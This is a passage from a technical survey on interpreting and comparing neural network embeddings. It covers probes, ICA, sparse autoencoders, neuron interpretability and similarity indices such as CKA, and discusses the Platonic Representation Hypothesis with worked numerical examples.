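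Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, show why straight lines between final embeddings can produce strange outputs. Halfway along such a line, each token's score is the average of its scores at the two ends. Its probability is therefore proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities, the square root of their product. A token that is fairly likely at both ends beats one that is very likely at one end and very unlikely at the other:

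| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| End | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.099 |
| Halfway along the straight line | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

In a model that matches text to images, Park and colleagues found that the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" greatly favours pictures of black-and-white dogs. The same effect may explain some of the unrelated words that Wurgaft and colleagues saw on straight paths, although they edited an embedding a few layers before the output.

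The last row of the table corresponds to a second kind of straight line, which interpolates the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors instead of h. Park and colleagues used these coordinates to alter one property of the output, such as changing "maintain" to "maintains", while disturbing the other probabilities as little as possible. In their tests, this preserved unrelated probabilities better than adding a fixed vector to h. But when a few tokens had most of the probability, the required step often didn't exist, and they had to add a small constant to the diagonal of the metric to compute one. Ordinary straight steps in h also worked well when the total probability of the affected word pairs stayed roughly constant.

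### When the two approaches agree

For very small steps, the Hellinger distance is the Fisher length divided by √8. The distances Wurgaft and colleagues measure along the output curve are therefore Fisher lengths for their list of possible answers, apart from a constant factor. Their correlations can be read as a comparison between the two approaches.

They also tested the agreement in reverse, by choosing a series of output distributions along the output curve and searching for embeddings that would produce them. The resulting paths followed the embedding curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. The agreement was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

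This agreement depends on keeping to outputs that the model normally produces. The shortest path through all possible distributions from "certainly Monday" to "certainly Thursday" mixes the two answers directly, without passing through Tuesday or Wednesday, and has a Hellinger length of 1.11. The shortest path from "certainly Monday" to "certainly Tuesday" has the same length. For a confident model, an unrestricted output distance therefore can't show that Tuesday is closer to Monday than Thursday is. The order appears only if the path stays within ordinary outputs, or if the model leaves some probability on neighbouring days.

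The two approaches should agree best near the output, where differences between embeddings still affect the answer. In earlier layers, they can differ for good reasons. For example, a robot's distance to its target may matter several movements from now, so an output distance computed from the current movement could miss it. The fitted curve would include that information, but also differences that the model never uses.

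### What the investigator supplies

In the experiments with fitted curves, researchers chose the concept, the prompts and the groups to average, and different choices might have produced a different curve from the same model. Averages can also hide how scattered the individual embeddings are. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, Gupta and colleagues found that embeddings of the same weekday typically lay 0.65 loop radii from their average, while the averages for neighbouring weekdays were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The distance between two individual embeddings may therefore reflect their contexts more than their weekdays, even though the averages form a clean loop. For cells, a difference between laboratories could have the same effect.

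Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were unusually simple. The order of the days is known in advance, and the model's answer is a day, so the structure of the concept appears directly in the output. This is rare in scientific models. A DNA model, for instance, predicts DNA letters rather than species, so no set of possible answers corresponds to an evolutionary tree in its embeddings. To test such a structure, researchers would have to predict how moving an embedding from one species towards another should change the predicted letters, then compare the result with the effect of an equally large step in an unrelated direction.

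## Breaking an embedding into features that can be named

Two proteins can lie close together in an embedding because they fold alike, because they come from related species or because they happen to be the same length. The distance is a single number in every case. To find the reason for it, researchers look for directions in the embedding that match properties people have names for, and then work out how much each direction contributes. (Some properties follow a curve, as the weekdays do, and a single direction captures those only in part.)

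If v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular axes of length 1 that cover the whole space, the squared distance between two embeddings is

‖h − h′‖² = (v₁·h − v₁·h′)² + (v₂·h − v₂·h′)² + …

and each axis has its own term. This holds for any perpendicular axes, including ones that mean nothing, so the hard part is choosing them.

### Probes and control tasks

A researcher who already has a property y in mind can fit a linear probe,

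y ≈ w·h + b,

where the weights w and the constant b minimise the error on labelled examples. It is tempting to treat w as the direction in which the embedding holds the property, but the two can differ. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is y + n and the second is n, where n is noise. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, yet a change in y moves the embedding along the first axis only. The probe uses the second coordinate just to cancel the noise. To measure how much a property contributes to distances, it is better to turn the regression around and predict the embedding from the property.

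Linear probes can also score well on meaningless labels. If 500 labelled cells are in general position in a 512-dimensional embedding, some linear probe fits any set of yes-or-no labels perfectly, even coin flips. Testing the probe on new cells reveals this overfitting, but random labels can still pass the test if they are assigned by cell type. Suppose the cells belong to 40 types, each a tight cluster, and one coin flip per type sets the label for all its cells. A linear probe can learn these labels and predict them almost perfectly for new cells, because a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can divide 40 cluster centres in any way. High accuracy on "Is this an immune cell?" may therefore show only that the embedding keeps the types apart.

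Such a set of random labels is a *control task*. The probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control is its *selectivity*. A probe that scores 97% on immune-cell labels and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of 2 points, which is poor evidence of an "immune" direction. Holding out whole cell types is a stricter test, since a probe can succeed on the unseen types only if they share something with the types it was trained on.

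An untrained network is another useful control. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report that a linear readout could recover one simple property of the input with at least 98% accuracy from a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard software detected responses to human emotions in the brain of a dead salmon. They cite work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Before crediting training with a property, researchers should therefore run the same probe on the raw inputs and on an untrained copy of the network.

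### Splitting a cosine into axes

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) needs no labels. It first whitens the embeddings, then rotates them until the coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. A sum of several independent quantities tends to look more like a normal distribution than the quantities do, so the directions along which the data look least normal are good candidates for the unmixed quantities. If the underlying quantities are normal, the whitened data look the same under every rotation, and ICA cannot recover the original directions.

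Let ŝ be an embedding after this treatment, scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two inputs is then

cos = ŝ₁ŝ′₁ + ŝ₂ŝ′₂ + … + ŝ_dŝ′_d,

with one product for each of the d axes. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, applied this to GloVe, an older set of word embeddings with 300 numbers each. They named every axis after the words with the largest values on it. For "ultraviolet" and "light", the cosine splits as follows:

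| Axis | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Spectrum | 0.296 |
| Chemistry | 0.030 |
| Function words | 0.022 |
| Boxing | 0.014 |
| Police | 0.007 |
| The other 295 axes together | 0.116 |
| Total | 0.485 |

The spectrum axis accounts for 61% of the similarity. The boxing axis makes sense because "light" is also a weight class. But almost a quarter of the similarity comes from 295 axes that each add very little, and no short explanation covers them.

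Yamagiwa and his co-authors also give a test for which axes are statistically significant. For randomly chosen words, each coordinate behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and the product of two such coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/d, or 0.0033 here. The product on the spectrum axis is almost 90 times that. They multiply each p-value by 300 to correct for searching 300 axes. For this pair, only the spectrum and chemistry axes are significant at the 5% level, and the function-word axis is just short of it.

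PCA gives the same total of 0.485 as ICA on the whitened data, since the two methods differ by a rotation, but it spreads the total over many axes that nobody can name. When Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on GloVe and four language models, they could match more than 100 axes by meaning across all five. They found no such common axes among the principal components.

ICA also helps with the problem of arbitrary coordinates. Stretching the embedding by an invertible matrix D only rotates or reflects the whitened points, so ICA recovers the same axes apart from their order and signs. However, the sum explains the cosine between whitened embeddings, which may differ considerably from the cosine between the stored ones.

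### Sparse autoencoders

ICA can find at most as many axes as the embedding has numbers. A model of biology or language may well distinguish more properties than that, with only a few relevant to any one input. A *sparse autoencoder* allows for this by learning a *dictionary* of directions that is larger than the embedding's dimension. Its encoder turns an embedding h into a list of feature strengths a, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding from them:

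a = σ(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d a + b_d

Here σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary. A common training objective is

(1/d)‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature strengths to zero. The penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small, so many recent versions drop it and keep only the k largest for each input.

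Because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. This complicates the explanation of a similarity. Suppose one paper's abstract is about the spectra of exoplanets and another's is about the spectra of galaxies, and take three directions of length 1:

- The first abstract has strength 3 on "exoplanets" and 2 on "spectroscopy".
- The second has strength 2 on "spectroscopy" and 3 on "galaxies".
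- The spectroscopy direction has a dot product of 0.25 with each of the other two, which are perpendicular to each other.
- The autoencoder fails to reconstruct a leftover of length 3 in each abstract. The leftovers are perpendicular to the three directions and have a dot product of 4 with each other.

Each embedding then has length 5, and the dot product of the two is 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 4 = 11. Dividing each part by 25 gives the shares of the cosine:

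| Source of the similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Both abstracts have the spectroscopy feature | 0.16 |
| Exoplanets in one overlap with spectroscopy in the other | 0.06 |
| Spectroscopy in one overlaps with galaxies in the other | 0.06 |
| Leftovers without a name | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.44 |

The named feature that the abstracts share accounts for just over a third of their similarity, and the leftovers contribute the same amount. This is easy to miss because the cosine between the two reconstructed embeddings is 7/16, which also rounds to 0.44, even though the reconstructions lack 36% of each embedding's squared length. Comparing the lists of strengths directly avoids the overlaps, but the resulting cosine of 4/13, or 0.31, is a new measure of similarity and doesn't explain the original one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* deliberately uses the strengths as a separate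 embedding for analysing large collections of text. Users can then choose which properties count, which they can't do with ordinary embeddings.

The size of the dictionary also affects how features explain the similarity between two embeddings. If an abstract about telescopes has the embedding (1, 0) and one about observing planets with telescopes has the embedding (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71. In a dictionary with one direction for telescopes and one for planets, the shared telescope feature explains all of this similarity. A larger dictionary may add a direction for "observing planets with telescopes" at (0.71, 0.71), which encodes the second abstract more sparsely, with one feature instead of two. The two abstracts then have no feature in common, and the whole 0.71 comes from the overlap between the telescope direction and the new one, even though the embeddings haven't changed.

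### A dictionary for 425,000 abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on scientific literature in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a commercial OpenAI model to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers as 1,536 numbers each, then trained separate autoencoders for the two fields. Their three main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 directions, of which 16, 32 and 64, respectively, could be active at once.

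One language model then read the five abstracts that activated each feature most, along with some that didn't activate it, and named the feature. Another model, given only the name, predicted which of six further abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between its confidence and whether the feature activated was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. The correlations were lower for larger dictionaries, perhaps because finer features are harder to name.

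These results are good, but the test is lenient. Six abstracts are very few for judging one feature, though the median over thousands of features is much steadier. A name that is too broad can also pass, because the three abstracts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random and will seldom be closely related to its topic. An astronomer who wants to rely on a particular feature should test it on abstracts from neighbouring topics.

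The features ranged from narrow scientific topics to humorous writing and criticism of theories, so two abstracts can have similar embeddings partly because of how their authors write. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* likewise finds features for a sentence's meaning, grammar and practical function in E5-family embeddings. A researcher who uses text embeddings to map a field might want to first remove features unrelated to subject matter.

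O'Neill and colleagues also used their dictionaries to build a search tool. A user can strengthen or weaken a feature of the query, and the decoder turns the edited strengths back into an embedding to search with. *Towards Interpretable Scientific Foundation Models*, a workshop version of the work, proposes this kind of search for literature reviews.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Enlarging the dictionary reduces the reconstruction error only slightly. O'Neill and colleagues measured this error as a share of the embeddings' variance. With the number of active features fixed, it fell in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the size of the dictionary and α lies between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes only 8% to 12% of the error. If the trend continued, halving the error would take a dictionary about 47 to 320 times as large. Allowing more features to be active at once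 also lowers the error, but it makes each explanation longer.

Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed. With 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% recurred. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. They cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat transcripts, did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also object that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and that several features can appear to control the same behaviour.

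A dictionary can still be useful, because a feature can describe the data well without being the only good description. But a claim like "the model represents cell types with 40 features" applies to one dictionary, and a dictionary trained with another seed might have 25 or 60.

In biology, simulated data offer the clearest check, because the researcher knows the variables that generated them. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, uses simulations to examine when autoencoders recover those variables. With real cells, a feature that matches a known pathway is encouraging, but nobody has a full list of the variables to compare the dictionary with. Text has the same problem. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports that features of document embeddings are easier to name than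 those of language models' internal activations, but acknowledges that researchers don't fully understand how complete such sets of features are.

### Simple features take up most of the variance

A model may also rely on a property but represent it so weakly that every method based on variance misses it. Lampinen and colleagues showed this with networks whose task they controlled completely. In the basic experiment, they trained a four-layer network to compute two features, each with its own output, from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on lists that were not in its training data.

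They then asked how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature. With the average embedding subtracted, they fitted the best linear prediction Wf of the embedding h from the feature's value f, and computed the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − Wf‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²).

At this layer the two features serve the same function, since a linear readout turns each into an answer. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses these experiments for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, and grew most while the network was improving at the hard one.

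The researchers traced the gap to two causes. The first is that networks learn simple features sooner, and whatever they learn first tends to get more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The second is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. It can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is on as "at least one, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these methods produce different patterns in the hidden layer. So the researchers counted the variance explained by every combination of the hard feature's inputs, not just by the final answer. When they did this for networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished.

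Similar biases appeared in image networks and transformers, and usually persisted under weight decay and other changes to training. Features that were common in the data got more variance than rare ones, and in transformers the bias favoured features that had to appear early in the output. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed the bias, so no fixed factor can correct for it.

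The first two principal components of the trained network's embeddings show two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature scattered through each cluster. The hard feature is represented in later components, which few people plot. Someone who saw only the first two would reasonably conclude that the network does something very simple.

Regression has the same weakness. Neuroscientists often judge a model by how much of a brain's activity it predicts. If the brain had the same bias, a model without the hard feature would lose only about 5 points of R², which could look like a minor flaw. Studying single neurons can mislead in the same way, because most neurons in the network responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

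The most misleading results come from *representational similarity analysis*, which computes the distances between all pairs of inputs in two networks and correlates the two sets of distances. Consider an embedding with one coordinate for each feature, where the features are independent, each is on half of the time, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. Using squared distances, its correlation with a network that has only the easy feature is

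10/√(10² + 1²) = 0.995,

while its correlation with a network that has only the hard feature is 1/√101, or 0.10. By this measure, computing the hard feature makes almost no difference.

Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In a further experiment, networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs, so the networks with the most similar embeddings were not the ones that computed the most similar functions.

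Whitening would help in the two-coordinate example, where it raises the correlation with the hard-only network and lowers the other, bringing both to 0.71. In real embeddings it would also magnify noise, and it can't reassemble a hard feature that a network has spread over many directions. Sparse autoencoders share this bias because they minimise squared error. A dictionary that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained could completely omit a feature that accounts for 5%. This matters for biology because the obvious properties of a protein, such as its length, are probably easy features, while the properties biologists most want to learn about may be hard ones.

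Lampinen and colleagues think that analysing embeddings still reveals a great deal, provided that nobody takes a feature's share of the variance as a measure of its importance. They treat a pattern as representing a property if one can reliably decode the property from it and if altering the pattern changes behaviour as expected. Their own features pass both tests. But they warn that the features researchers find this way may be a biased sample of those a system uses. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, where a computer performs an orderly calculation on data that stay encrypted throughout, so the stored patterns don't reveal the calculation.

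### Are single neurons already the right axes?

Probes, ICA and sparse autoencoders all construct new directions, but a network already has axes of its own, its neurons. In the current debate, a neuron is one hidden unit in a transformer's MLP layers. These layers apply a nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, so rotating the axes would generally change what the network computes. The axes are therefore not arbitrary, but researchers disagree about whether individual neurons mean anything on their own.

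For several years most researchers thought that individual neurons didn't correspond to single, nameable features. *NeuronScope* (2026) states the usual view that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several distinct, often unrelated patterns. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was *superposition*, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores them along overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent several. If so, reading neurons one by one can't separate the concepts, which was the main argument for sparse autoencoders.

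In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original examples, now blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on its architecture. Later design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. When the network had less room, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than unrelated ones. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

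Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history can call that a single job, but someone who saw only the texts that activate the neuron might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on where one sets such thresholds.

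In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. They chose this approach because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, the network's running total. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases.

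Naming a neuron by its output is clarifying, but the name may not describe the topic of the inputs that activate it. This complicates explanations of distance. A text about password security and a text about the Gospels would share an active neuron because both call for the word "John", not because they are about the same thing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper to Cammarata's, studies neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

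inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which applies the switching-off test to 23 open models with the same limit of 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. For Goodfire's model, including the expert that every token passes through raises the share from 8% to between 12% and 18%, depending on how the neurons are ranked. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because tokens were sorted before they reached the neurons. testingthewaters (2026) also replied quickly, asking in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether the descriptions would hold for unusual inputs, such as gibberish or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

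Sparsity and meaning are separate, so these counts don't refute the 90% figure. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet repeated the labelling, though inneratom-ai has announced a study. The evidence seems strong enough to reject the old assumption that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures, at least for strong activations in current language models. That evidence comes from language and image models, so a protein or DNA model would need its own audit.

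Even if Cammarata is right, the coordinates of a typical embedding are not neurons. People usually take embeddings from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping, compressed features there but not among the neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression. One can still connect the two. Before the final rescaling, an embedding from the stream is exactly

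h = h₀ + (outputs of the attention layers) + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …,

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and wᵢ is the vector it adds (plus any constant terms that the layers add). The neurons' vectors thus act as a dictionary that the network itself supplies, with no reconstruction error. But they overlap, as an autoencoder's directions do, and the attention outputs still need an explanation of their own. The list is also very long: if the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly intact, a full account of one distance would have hundreds of thousands of terms, each with a readable name.

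## Repeating the reading on retrained and different models

A named direction, or a pair of proteins that lie close together, may exist in one network and be missing from another. The most direct check is to express the finding as a number, such as the rank of one cell type among another's neighbours, and compute it again in other models. Syrota and colleagues recomputed distances between images in 30 retrained generative models. Training a large biological model even twice is often too expensive, so researchers usually compare published models, which differ in size, design and training data at once. Many also use a *similarity index*, a single number for how alike two whole embeddings are.

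### What each index ignores

Suppose two models process the same inputs. Put their embeddings in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. The columns of X don't correspond to those of Y, and there may be more of them in one table, so one can't simply subtract one table from the other. Four common indices avoid this problem in different ways:

- *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of the correlations is the score.
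- *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), in its linear form, takes the dot product of every pair of inputs in each model. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting lists. The formula that Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, give for CKA then reduces to ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖).
- *Procrustes distance* rotates and reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other. It is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps that remain.
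- *Neighbour overlap* is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common.

If one embedding X consists of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another embedding Y consists of the same points with the first coordinate tripled, then XᵀY is diag(12, 4), XᵀX is diag(4, 4) and YᵀY is diag(36, 4). Their CKA score is 160/(5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78.

| Index | Result | Changes that it ignores |
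|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | Shifts and any invertible linear map |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | Shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | 4, where 0 is a perfect match | Shifts, rotations and reflections |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | Anything that leaves each point's list of neighbours the same |

The two embeddings are the same under CCA and neighbour overlap but differ under the other two measures. The choice of measure should depend on the claim. If a later layer can undo the stretch, the two models may make identical predictions, and CCA is appropriate because the stretch doesn't affect it. But a CCA of 1 doesn't support a claim about distances, since some distances here differ by a factor of three.

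CKA can also be high even when a feature that matters is nearly absent, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. If one multiplies the first coordinate by a very large number instead of 3, the second coordinate contributes almost nothing to distances, yet CKA never falls below 0.71.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) treats such choices as members of one family. To compute a *shape metric*, the user picks a set of permitted changes, such as rotations or reorderings of the neurons, and finds the smallest distance between two embeddings that these changes can achieve. To ignore all invertible linear maps, the user first whitens both embeddings. A setting α controls the amount of whitening, from full at 0 to none at 1.

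Shape metrics also obey the triangle inequality, so two models that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. The distance 1 − CKA can break this rule. Models A and C could each have a CKA of 0.87 with model B, which makes both distances 0.13, while A and C have a CKA of 0.5 and so a distance of 0.5. Using the angle whose cosine is the CKA fixes this. In this example, the angles are about 30°, 30° and 60°. The triangle inequality matters for clustering models or drawing a family tree of them.

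### High scores from random numbers

Similarity scores need a baseline, because chance alone can produce high ones. If X and Y contain independent draws from a bell curve, with n rows and d columns each, their linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 numbers per embedding, two tables of noise score about 0.8. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the effect. In *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) derive an estimator of CKA whose bias shrinks faster as the number of inputs grows.

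Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out a second source of inflation. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, so their best match tends to be higher even if the models have nothing in common. Their correction works for any index:

1. Compute the score, including the search for the best pair of layers.
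2. Shuffle the rows of one model, with the same shuffle for all its layers, so that inputs no longer match. Repeat the whole calculation.
3. Do this a few hundred times and find the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. If the real score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report zero.

For example, s = 0.6 and τ = 0.5 give a corrected score of 0.2. The procedure assumes that all rows are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Cells from a handful of donors break this assumption, so one would have to restrict the shuffles to preserve the grouping. Neighbour overlap needs less correction, because its chance level doesn't depend on how wide the embeddings are.

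### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a large set of scientific models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. A short early version of the paper covered 49 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The full version lists 59, including a random baseline and three language models that each appear three times with different prompts. The models take as input chemical formulas written as text, three-dimensional positions of atoms, or protein sequences and structures. The researchers gave them the same structures, took the embeddings from the last hidden layer, and compared them mainly with a version of CKA that concentrates on near neighbours.

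The early version reports modest agreement between different types of model for molecules and materials, and strong agreement among protein models. It also finds that the training dataset shaped the embeddings more than the architecture did. In an example from the full version, eSEN and EqV2, two networks with different architectures, agreed more closely when both were trained on the materials dataset OMat24 than two eSEN networks did when trained on different datasets.

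The pattern reversed when the researchers tested the models on large molecules unlike the materials most of the models had been trained on. The models grouped by architecture instead. Their predictions were poor, yet their embeddings were more similar, by measures of overall layout, than on familiar materials. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the embeddings had all lost much the same information. Models can therefore agree closely because they all lack the same information, and anyone who compares models on a new kind of cell or protein should check that they predict something correctly for it.

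The full version also claims that models converge as they improve. The smaller a model's error in predicting the energy of OMat24 materials, the more its embeddings resembled those of the best model, UMA Medium. But UMA was itself trained on OMat24. A model trained on the same data would probably be both more accurate on this test and more similar to UMA, so the trend could partly reflect shared data. The researchers also see the trend within model families, including among EqV2 networks of different sizes trained on the same data, where differences in training data don't explain it.

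### Do all good models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. To test it, they used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. They embedded the pictures with a vision model and the captions with a language model, then measured the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Stronger language models had more neighbours in common with vision models.

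Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models. Their correction for chance lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 when they used Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 when they used neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on distances, and call this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

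*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. This score also generally rose with the models' capacity, so the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours.

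They then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% mismatch removes about 60% of the weight, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. Some decline is inevitable, because any mismatch lowers the score. It is more informative that the advantage of larger models shrank as the requirement tightened. This suggests that a statement based on an embedding, such as "these two proteins are neighbours", is more likely to hold in another model than "this protein is twice as far away as that one".

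### Neighbours among 15 million

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse, because among only 1,024 pictures a car's nearest neighbours may just be the few other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million items. The share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In the larger set, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

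*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours among millions is a much stricter test than ten among a thousand. This is correct, and Koepke and colleagues found stable overlap when they enlarged the neighbourhood to 1% of the dataset. But they also ran the strict test on pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, and the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so models of the same type can pass the strict test that models of different types fail.

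In a separate test on labelled photographs, vision and language models largely agreed on how the classes are arranged, but less on the finer ordering of the photographs. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from how the models organise information, rather than from details missing from the captions.

Whether stronger language models agree better with vision models also depends on the test data. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a weak to moderate trend with short, noisy captions but a clearer one with careful human descriptions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision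 model was 0.66 on the careful descriptions, and still 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

Herbst and colleagues found that the neighbour overlap between the best pairs of vision and language models was just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same type. In the pairs whose layers they mapped in full, the final layers never gave the best match. If the same is true of models of matter, Edamadaka and colleagues may have underestimated the agreement by comparing only last hidden layers.

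Together, these tests support a limited form of the hypothesis. Vision and language models share broad categories and many rough neighbour relations, more than chance would produce. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the models share one set of distances.

### When equal outputs force similar embeddings

Some agreement between models follows from mathematics alone. Many classifiers and language models give label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the embedding of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that, for a large family of such models, two models that assign the same probabilities have embeddings related by a linear map. The proof requires the embeddings and label vectors to vary in every direction. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply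 Representational Similarity?* notes that GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens and an embedding of about a thousand numbers, easily has enough label vectors.

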